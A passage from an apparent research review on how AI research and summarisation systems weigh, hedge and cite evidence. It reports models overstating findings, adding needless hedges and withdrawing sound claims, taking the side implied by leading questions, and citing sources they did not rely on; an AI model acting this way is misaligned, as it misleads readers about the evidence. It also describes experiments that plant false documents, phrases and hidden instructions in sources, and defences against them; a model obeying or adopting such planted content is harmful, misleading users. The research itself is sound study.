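A model can broaden a claim even when it has only one source. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 machine-written summaries with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. The summaries came from ten models, all now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

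The researchers looked for three changes in the summaries. The first was turning a statement about the people in a study into one about a whole category, as in "statins reduce heart attacks". Linguists call a statement like this, with no "some" or "most", a generic. The second was moving a result from the past tense to the present, and the third was turning a finding into a recommendation. According to one original text, two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

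The table gives the share of texts with at least one of these broader conclusions, for 100 medical abstracts and for four models' summaries of them. The researchers asked for the summaries with or without an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
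| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

Most of the errors made conclusions broader. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who summarise medical articles for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The gap might have been smaller if the models had been compared with press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

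These figures measure how far a model's claims depart from the source, not whether the evidence supports them. Changing "surgery was associated with fewer cancers" to "surgery is associated with fewer cancers" counts as an overgeneralisation even if the study was good enough to justify the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were warranted, so their results show that most of these models changed the scope of the source's claims, but not how often the new claims were wrong.

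### Why systems overstate

One likely cause is that systems such as Luna and Sonnet 5 open few of the pages they cite, and the parts of a paper that are easiest to find tend to be the most confident. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly different sections of articles in eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the abstract stated the result more strongly than the discussion section, which was the most cautious. The two exceptions covered the humanities and the social sciences. All eight journals came from one publisher and a single model did the rating, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

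Abstracts can themselves also be too broad. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of studies evaluating AI generalise from the models tested to "AI" as a whole. A system that copies such an abstract faithfully will repeat the overstatement.

Opening more pages is not enough by itself to prevent overstated claims. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench, yet 55% of its conclusions there scored 3 or more. When QUEST visits a page, it receives extracts that another model selected to fit QUEST's search goal, so it can easily miss contrary evidence.

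Models may also read general statements (generics) too broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, how widely research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". For generics, psychologists' ratings were about a third of a point lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were about half a point lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were a quarter of a point higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were half a point higher. The researchers also asked how best to report a significant result. Most people (64%) chose "this study suggests that the treatment is effective", and 6% chose "the treatment is effective". ChatGPT-5 chose "the treatment is effective" most often (52%), while DeepSeek usually made the same choice as most people.

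The type of question also affects smoothing. Singha Roy and colleagues saw more of it with the comparative questions discussed in the last section. They also saw more when users asked for an overview of a topic, since systems then tended to generalise from single findings. The number of sources is a less convincing cause. Systems that cite more documents smooth more on average, and Gemini cites the most. But within any one system, reports with more sources scored about the same for smoothing as those with fewer.

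Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training contributes to claims that go beyond the evidence. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer confident answers that apply widely. Neither study tested this explanation.

### What reduces overstatement

Singha Roy and colleagues tested two remedies with Luna and Sonnet 5. They gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited in its first report, turned off web search, and asked for a new report. They also tried adding instructions to state the conditions of each result, say where sources disagree, not combine findings into a stronger conclusion, and avoid conclusive language unless the evidence warrants it. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

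| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions name much the same faults that SmoothScore measures, so some improvement is unsurprising. But they helped Luna little until it also had the full documents, since a model can only report limitations it has read about.

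One question was about two papers, LIMO and s1, on training models to reason. Luna first wrote that LIMO "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance", a claim that scored 4. With the full documents, it wrote that LIMO reported higher scores but that the two studies had tested their models differently, so the figures did not establish which was better. This claim scored 1. The remedies didn't improve every sentence. The answer written with both the full documents and the instructions called LIMO "the more explanatory and curation-focused paper", a claim that scored 3.

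A system may not need the full text of every source to improve a report. In another test, Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using only the evidence that SmoothScore had collected, and their marks for overall quality on an expert-written grading scheme rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points. When they used the full documents, which were five to ten times as long, their marks rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points. Revising with neither the evidence nor the documents added about a point or less.

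General requests for accuracy have worked less well. In the tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Perhaps the instruction failed because it covered inaccuracy in general rather than a specific kind. Peters and Chin-Yee also tested older models, so the two experiments can't show whether the wording made the difference.

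Checking each source separately looks like a promising way to catch overstated claims. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had already studied them. The models could search only earlier papers. In 43 cases an answer claimed that a cited paper settled all or nearly all of the question, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When the models then checked each paper against the question separately, with the full text where it was available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

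### Excessive hedging

The same answers were often too cautious about their main point. When asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of Zyskind's questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so clearly. Most of the others called the question open but described earlier work as having covered most of it, so overstating the sources made the answer vaguer. The gap between yes-or-no answers and ordinary ones tended to be larger in more capable models.

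Zyskind then assembled Astra's answers from the model's own yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the papers, which raised the share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. Asking models to state their judgement first raised the share only from 52% to 63% across six systems with the same papers, because the answers went on to describe earlier work in a way that made the question sound partly answered again.

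*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) studies qualifications that have no basis in the material a model was given. The researchers asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs about results, the originals contained 0.04 such qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's revisions and 1.30 in GPT-6-Astra's. Astra also withdrew 7.9% of the original claims, while no other model withdrew more than 1%.

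The wording of the request largely determined how much the models hedged. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the models added almost no hedges. The models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Astra added fewer when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, but still far more than when asked only to polish. The request to match claims to the evidence resembles the calibration instructions that reduced smoothing, so those instructions may also have added some needless caution.

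Some of the caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared a sample of Astra's changes with the full papers. Of 48 changes to the authors' claims, both students considered 28 warranted and 10 unnecessary. Every change to a claim that both thought overstated was warranted. Added qualifications were warranted less often. Of 60 that three models added, both students called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. In one unnecessary change, the authors had used readability scores to show that certain summaries simplified their articles more than others did, but Astra wrote that the summaries' authorship and length "do not establish the degree of simplification".

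Automatic evaluation can encourage this cautious style. Two AI reviewers gave the cautious rewrites higher marks than the polished ones, and lowered their marks by 0.82 points out of 10 when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. Four human readers found the cautious versions harder to read and thought their authors less certain, but answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. Similarly, SmoothScore measures whether claims go further than the evidence, so a claim that greatly understates the evidence can still score 1.

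A hedge is useful only if it shows readers where to be careful. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but the difference was too small for hedging to identify errors reliably. Given one wrong and one right answer chosen at random, a reader who guessed that the more hedged one was wrong would be correct about 56% of the time.

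Telling a model to hedge everything can also make its answers less comprehensive. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested two open models with an instruction to use words such as "may" and "might" instead of stating facts directly, and their answers became about 26% less comprehensive. Such an instruction would not have helped much with S2 either. "The four-day week might have reduced turnover" sounds cautious but doesn't tell the reader why the claim is in doubt. It would be more useful to write "Turnover fell, but the trial had no control group," which gives the reason.

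## Sources that conflict, repeat one another or mislead

Source C repeats source A, so a writer with sources A, B and C has only two pieces of evidence about the four-day week, and they disagree. Before writing S3, the claim that four-day weeks reduce turnover, the writer should notice the disagreement, judge which study is better, and count A only once.

### Grounds for lowering certainty

Medicine has detailed rules for judging a body of evidence. Under the GRADE rating scheme, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating on five grounds, to a minimum of "very low". The table applies these grounds to A and B.

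| Ground | Meaning | Source A (20 UK software firms) | Source B (40 Spanish factories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The study's design could have produced the result | No control group, so a weak job market could explain the fall | Has a control group, but the factories may have chosen for themselves whether to shorten the week |
| Inconsistency | Studies of the same question disagree | Turnover fell | No difference |
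| Indirectness | The people or setting differ from those in the question | Weak guide to factories | Weak guide to software firms |
| Imprecision | Too few cases to exclude chance | Depends on how many people left | "No difference" may mean too few leavers to detect one |
| Publication bias | Studies with welcome results are likelier to appear | Firms pleased with a trial have more reason to publicise it | Less of a worry for a study that found no effect |

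Researchers outside medicine can use the same list. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to route tasks between AI models, adapted the list to computing research and rated the certainty of every performance comparison as low or very low.

The five grounds work as a checklist of defeaters. Inconsistency usually means that one study rebuts a conclusion drawn from another, as B rebuts S3. The other grounds are mostly undercutting defeaters.

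Imprecision is easy to overlook because a percentage looks the same whatever the size of the study. If A's firms employed 200 people in total, turnover of 9% instead of 12% means 18 people left instead of 24, which could easily be chance. With 2,000 employees, it means 180 instead of 240, a difference that chance would seldom produce. If B's data fit anything from a four-point fall in turnover to a four-point rise, B does not contradict A, and a writer who reports that "studies disagree" treats an inconclusive result as evidence of no effect.

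A has no comparison group, so a reviewer would probably rate the evidence for S2, the claim that the shorter week reduced turnover at A's firms, as very low certainty. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, pairs high certainty with a plain statement, moderate with "probably", low with "may" and very low with "very uncertain". On that scale, S2 becomes "It is very uncertain whether the shorter week reduced turnover at those firms."

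### The arithmetic of repeated evidence

Suppose a reader gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A report then appears that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent report of the same strength raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the second report repeats the first, then once the first had appeared, the second was equally likely whether the claim was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

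| Reports cited | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 50% |

A row of citations doesn't show whether the sources are independent. Five links after a sentence may lead to five investigations or to five newspapers that ran the same agency story. If the agency story is wrong, a reader who checks each link will find the same error on every page and be more convinced by it.

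Many sources fall between the two columns. A journalist might repeat A's figures but also telephone three of the firms, and two research teams might analyse the same staff survey in different ways. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors of equal size, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard formula. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ, then *k* sources are worth this many independent ones:

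> *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, two sources are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.82. The total never exceeds two, however many sources the writer adds.

Applying any of this requires finding out where each source got its information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs its judge model to trace every cited page to its "evidence root", meaning the interviews, measurements or data behind it, and to ignore how many outlets appear. A and C share a root, while B has its own.

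Copies are common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndication. The true share is higher because the sample left out many matching articles and software that compares wording misses some copies. The software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions reworded by language models.

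### How models count copies

Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation. They gave four models false claims about invented people, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge, and varied the number of news reports making each claim. In one version, they added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of a single agency story. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

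| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims with one report and 76% with three copies of it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the note, it accepted none. It seems to have taken the note as a reason to reject the story, when it should have counted the three copies as one report. It also accepted every claim when the three reports differed in wording, although different wording does not make reports independent. All four models are now old.

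Newer models follow instructions about copies more exactly, which can also do harm. Shao and colleagues gave four models puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and six reports about it, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly for every puzzle. Three agreeing reports from one source deserved three times the weight of a single report if their errors were independent, 1.7 times if the correlation was 0.3, and no extra weight if they were copies.

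The researchers then told the models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost exactly in all 744 puzzles where the reports erred independently, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they had to discard good evidence. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. Counting each source once is therefore a good rule for reprints but a poor one for, say, three separate experiments from one laboratory.

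### One-sided answers to contested questions

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that counts the sources that contradict a claim as well as those that support it. Most citation checks test only whether some source supports the claim. A language model splits an answer into small claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. These labels are used to calculate two scores, and lower is better for both. CS-C is the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents. CS-R is the share of contradicting documents among those that either support or contradict a claim, averaged over all the claims.

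In the four-day-week answer, documents A and C support S3 and B contradicts it. B has no bearing on S1 or S2, which concern only A's firms. S3 is the only one of the three claims with documents on both sides, so CS-C is 1/3. CS-R is 1/3 for S3 and zero for S1 and S2, an average of 1/9. A writer could lower CS-R by changing S3 to "Turnover fell in one trial but not in another", because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it.

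The example also shows a weakness in the method, because C, a news article that adds no evidence, improves the score for S3. Without C, the ratio would be 1/2. Adding nine more reprints of A to the current set would lower it to 1/12. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives every document equal weight, whatever its reliability.

On 2,293 test items, the labelling method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting passages on 100 contested topics and asked for three-paragraph reports. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in the reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Instructions to hedge and acknowledge disagreement made little difference, and the most detailed instructions raised the share for one model. These figures may exaggerate the problem. A report that attributes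 opposite views to different sources is balanced as a whole, but the method can split it into two claims that each take a side.

Telling a model about a conflict can improve its answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common mistakes, four models' accuracy rose by one to four percentage points when they answered again after being told which of their claims had documents both for and against them. But a model that resolves conflicts by majority will go wrong wherever an error is popular. In one failure, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages contradicted it.

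The wording of a question can also determine which side an answer takes. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of public search and research tools by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, used 168 debate questions, many of them leading, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. It counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements for both sides. In August 2025, 55% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 63% from Perplexity's, 80% from Gemini's and 95% from Copilot's. None of the answers from You.com's ARI, which listed about 200 sources per answer, were one-sided. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about the same debate from opposite directions, its answer took the side implied by the question each time.

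These systems are old, and a one-sided answer is not always bad. Someone who asks why a policy failed may only want the reasons, and on some questions nearly all the evidence points one way. The measure is also lenient, because an answer can pass with a single opposing sentence. But when two users ask opposite leading questions and each gets a one-sided answer full of real citations, both learn too little, and neither can tell from the citations that the other side exists.

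### False sources that look credible

A false document on a narrow point may be the only source that addresses it, so the reader has no conflicting source as a warning. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added credible-looking but false documents to the sources available to deep research systems. They used 100 research tasks, each with one conclusion they had confirmed to be false, and counted how often the final report endorsed that conclusion, excluding reports that only mentioned or refuted it.

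In two open-source systems, each tested with three models, no report endorsed the false conclusion when the false documents were absent. With one false document present, 54.7% of reports did. Adding more documents made little difference, with 61.0% endorsing it at three documents and 58.3% at five. The document's rank in the search results also had little effect. Google's Gemini Deep Research was more resistant to a single false document (27%) but reached 54% with three.

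Appearance mattered more than quantity. In the open-source systems, reports adopted the false conclusion 61% of the time when it appeared in the style of an academic paper and 37.5% when it appeared as a social media post. The institution's apparent prestige had a smaller effect in these systems but a large one in Gemini, where adoption fell from 54% for the most prestigious institutions to 8% for the least. The systems relied on how a document looked when they could have checked whether other evidence supported it, although preferring papers from well-known institutions is usually sensible.

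The models could recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged misleading, and those five included the three models used in the open-source systems. The systems therefore failed because they did not check the documents during the research, or did not act on doubts about them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model can examine a suggested answer and explicitly reject it, yet the suggestion still determines its final answer.

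Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on one of the open-source systems, and both reduced adoption, but not enough. Without them, adoption ranged from 60% to 76% depending on the model. Instructing the system to treat sources as unverified until independent evidence confirmed them reduced this to between 37% and 57%. Adding a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both defences worked best for two of the models but worse than either alone for the third, perhaps because the checking agent searched the same contaminated sources. The experiment does not measure how often systems encounter such documents on the web.

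In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rate their belief in false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without credible-looking evidence. The evidence raised the scores by 93.0% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rose from 1.94 to 3.91. In 29% of cases, models also replaced a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one.

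Some of that change is reasonable. A person who sees good evidence for a claim should believe it more, and human experts judged 89.5% of this evidence credible. The models in this test could only judge the evidence they were given. Being swayed is harder to justify for Zhu and colleagues' systems, because they could search for confirmation.

In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave models the abstracts of medical studies and asked for an overall conclusion. Judge models then compared each conclusion with the published one. Average scores ranged from about 2.5 to 3.2 out of 5 with the real abstracts. They fell to about 1 when the researchers reversed the findings in the abstracts, because the models wrote conclusions that fitted the false findings. Ha and colleagues call this a failure to reject misinformation. But those conclusions could pass the "according to" test, since they follow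 from the abstracts.

### Comparison with systematic reviews

Systematic reviews provide a standard for judging how well models weigh evidence. Reviewers search for every study that meets criteria set in advance, judge its quality and combine the results. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, publishes some of the most respected reviews in medicine, and several tests use its conclusions as the correct answers.

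In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, along with the studies that the reviewers had used. The possible answers were that an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, that the effect was uncertain, or that the data were insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, was right 62.4% of the time.

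Disagreement between studies and reviewers explains much of the shortfall. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study, read alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, but on only 41% when none did. This can happen when five small, badly designed trials each report a benefit but careful reviewers conclude that the effect is uncertain. Models did worst when the reviewers' answer was "uncertain", and a prompt that told them to grade each study's design didn't fix this. Polzak and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of scepticism towards weak findings.

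These models are out of date, and later tests have made the task harder by requiring systems to find the studies themselves. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) used about 9,200 Cochrane questions and blocked eight systems from accessing the reviews. They split each answer into single facts and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and the share of the review's concluding facts that the answer covers. The best of the eight, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 out of 1. Consumer tools such as Google's AI Overview, which could look up the review, still scored only between 0.361 and 0.522. An answer also loses marks for omissions and for true facts that the review doesn't contain, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the answer is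 false.

Gumus tested four open models in October 2026 on 65 questions from newly published Cochrane reviews. When the models could find the review, they scored between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1 and seldom got the direction of an effect wrong. The failure rate was 2.3% for answers where the model had read the review and 29.8% where it had never found it. With the review hidden, scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57, partly because many runs reached their limit before giving an answer. Reporting an expert synthesis is therefore much easier than producing one. For a question like the one about four-day weeks, where the user may have no such review, the lower scores are the better guide.

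Even with the review available, the answers often overstated its certainty. Depending on the system, 19% to 33% of answers used wording that did not fit the GRADE level, and 78% of the mismatches were too strong. Nearly all of these answers gave an acceptable level but used wording that did not match it, for example by rating evidence as low in certainty and then stating that a treatment "makes little or no difference". The problem was worst for low-certainty evidence, where 48% of answers had the wrong wording. This resembles smoothing, except that readers can use the rating in the same answer to correct the wording. Gumus wrote the marking scheme alone, and doctors have not yet finished reviewing it.

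### Resolving a conflict or displaying it

An answer that has found both A and B can present the two results and stop, or it can say which deserves more weight.

One reason to present the conflict without giving a verdict is that models weigh evidence unreliably, as the comparisons with systematic reviews show. Readers can correct a bad judgement only if they see both results. They also know things that the system doesn't. The owner of a Spanish factory, for example, should care more about B than the owner of a London software firm should, whatever the general verdict. Liu and colleagues want report-writing systems to bring out disagreements instead of committing to one view.

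The argument for resolving the conflict is that most users asked because they couldn't weigh the evidence themselves. Presenting studies A and B without comment suggests that they are equally good, although B lasted twice as long and had a control group. This is worse when one source is false, because a system that finds one of Zhu and colleagues' fabricated documents and writes that "sources disagree" presents it as a serious view. Doctors value Cochrane reviews because the reviewers reach a conclusion and say how certain it is.

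How an answer should handle conflicting sources depends on why they conflict. Some sources only seem to conflict. For example, two pages may give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because they date from different years, and the answer should give the latest figure with its date. If one source is plainly mistaken, the answer should follow the better one and mention the error only if readers are likely to come across it. If the sources disagree about values, evidence cannot settle the dispute, so the answer should set out the positions and let the reader choose.

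When real studies conflict, the answer should say which one carries more weight and why, and include the other result so that a reader can disagree. The marked inference for S3 in Section 4 does both. If the evidence is evenly matched, like the conflicting reports of Pollock's two friends about the weather, the answer should say so and, if possible, name the evidence that would settle the matter, such as a controlled trial in software firms.

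## Whether the model relied on the sources it cites

As defined in Section 1, a citation is causally faithful if the source influenced what the model wrote. A source can fully support a sentence without having influenced it.

Wallat and colleagues drew this distinction for citations in 2024. They call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and influenced it. Support and influence are easier to treat separately, because a citation can have either without the other. The table adapts their example of a user who asks for the capital of Germany and gets the answer "Berlin".

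| | The model relied on the page | The model did not rely on the page |
|---|---|---|
| **The page supports the answer** | The model reads that Berlin is the capital, answers from the page and cites it. | The model already knows the answer and cites a page that agrees. |
| **The page does not support the answer** | The model reads that Bonn is no longer the capital, concludes that it must be Berlin, and cites the page about Bonn. | The model already knows the answer and cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". |

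A reader who opens the link will notice if the page is only about Bonn or nightlife, but can't tell the two cases in the top row apart.

An answer can rely on the source it cites and still be wrong. When the deep research systems in the last section adopted conclusions from false documents, any citations to those documents were causally faithful.

Wallat and colleagues call the case in the right-hand column post-rationalisation, where the model answers from what it learned in training and then searches the documents for something that fits. They describe any citation that a system adds after writing the answer as unfaithful by design. That seems too strong for Anthropic's CitationAgent, which works with documents from the system's own research and may well cite the one a sentence came from.

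### Planting a phrase in another source

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then added a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added phrase doesn't make that passage support the statement, so they treated a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

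The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, in 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

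When the altered passage was relevant but had not been cited, the model moved its citation to that passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are not directly comparable with the 57% for Command R+, because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original source to cite the altered one.

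As a control, the researchers also counted citations to the same passage without the planted phrase. This control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, those passages score 100% even without the planted phrase. When the researchers counted only citations for the same claim, the phrase attracted a citation 11% to 20% of the time.

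Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation. The instructions told the model to answer from the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage did contain the claim's words. The experiment also tests only where the model puts a citation, so the model may have learned about Ledger's role from the article and merely put the link in the wrong place.

Training a model to find correct answers did not fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on one set of questions. The tests would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. The rewards did not depend on whether the citations were right, so the training did not directly encourage better citation.

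### Altering a fact in the sources

A more direct test is to make the sources contradict the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, such as a year, with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it gave the original number, it had answered from memory, because that number no longer appeared in the passages.

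In six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of claims came from memory. Within one model family, the rate tended to rise with size. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of claims from memory still had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. An early version changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the correct year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.

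The result also depends on how believable the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved it by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model may therefore use a plausible passage and reject an absurd one, which is sensible. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model gave both the passage's number and the one it had learned in training, and noted that the source seemed wrong, which is more useful to a reader than either number alone.

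The experiment also shows that asking a model the same question with search turned off reveals little about whether it relied on its sources, because a model that knows an answer may still go by what it reads. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any documents for 220 of the claims, but for 191 of these it followed the altered passages when it had them.

All these models are small by current standards, and the questions were about simple facts, so the rates may be quite different for a current deep research system writing a long report.

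### Removing sources and ContextCite

Researchers can also remove a source and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same sentence. Doing this for each source in turn, called leave-one-out, is slow for a long list because every source requires a separate run. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds it up by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but smaller stand-ins match the original model's results less closely.

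Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove many random combinations of sources and fit a simple model to the results. Let *vᵢ* be 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and let *f*(*v*) be the probability that the language model writes the sentence from the sources that remain. The method finds the weights that best fit this equation:

> log[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))] ≈ *b* + *w₁v₁* + *w₂v₂* + … + *w_d v_d*

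The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit. The weight *wᵢ* is the score for source *i*, and a high score means the sentence depends on that source. The fitting method, LASSO, suits this task because it pushes small weights to zero, and a sentence usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues treated each of 98 sentences as a source and needed only 32 random combinations of them.

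In the four-day-week example, S1 is "Turnover fell by a quarter in a trial of 20 UK software firms." Suppose the model has a 90% probability of writing S1 if it is given the trial (source A), the news article that repeats it (source C) or both, and a 10% probability if it is given neither. Ignoring LASSO's adjustment, the best fit is −1.1 + 2.2*v*(A) + 2.2*v*(C).

| Sources present | Probability of S1 | Log odds | Fitted log odds |
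|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| A only | 90% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| C only | 90% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| A and C | 90% | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Leave-one-out would give both A and C a score of zero, because removing either one leaves the probability at 90%. ContextCite gives each a score of 2.2, which shows that both matter. But its fitted values are off by 1.1 in every row, because adding separate effects can't represent a case where either source is enough. If C were not among the sources, A's score would be 4.4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend leaving some combinations of sources out of the fit and using them to check its predictions.

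Removing a page can also fail to show that the model relied on it. Suppose a page gives a person's year of birth and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so the model would still write it without the page, and the page gets a low score for that sentence.

The most serious difficulty is that the model may already know a fact. It can then write the sentence without any sources, so every source scores close to zero. These scores show that the model could have written the sentence without the sources, but not that it did. Abbas and colleagues found that, on Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite's scores were no better than chance at distinguishing whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

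ContextCite works much better when the model couldn't have produced the text from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to make a model give a particular response, and ContextCite identified the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Removal tests also require the probability the model assigns to a given sentence, which the companies behind the leading models generally don't provide. Tests that alter a fact in a source require only control over what the model reads, but ordinary users of deep research systems don't have that either.

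### Reading the model's internal activity

Some researchers examine the model's internal activity instead. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. They gave the model the same question twice, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the internal activity from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured whether this made the model more or less likely to start a citation instead of ending the sentence.

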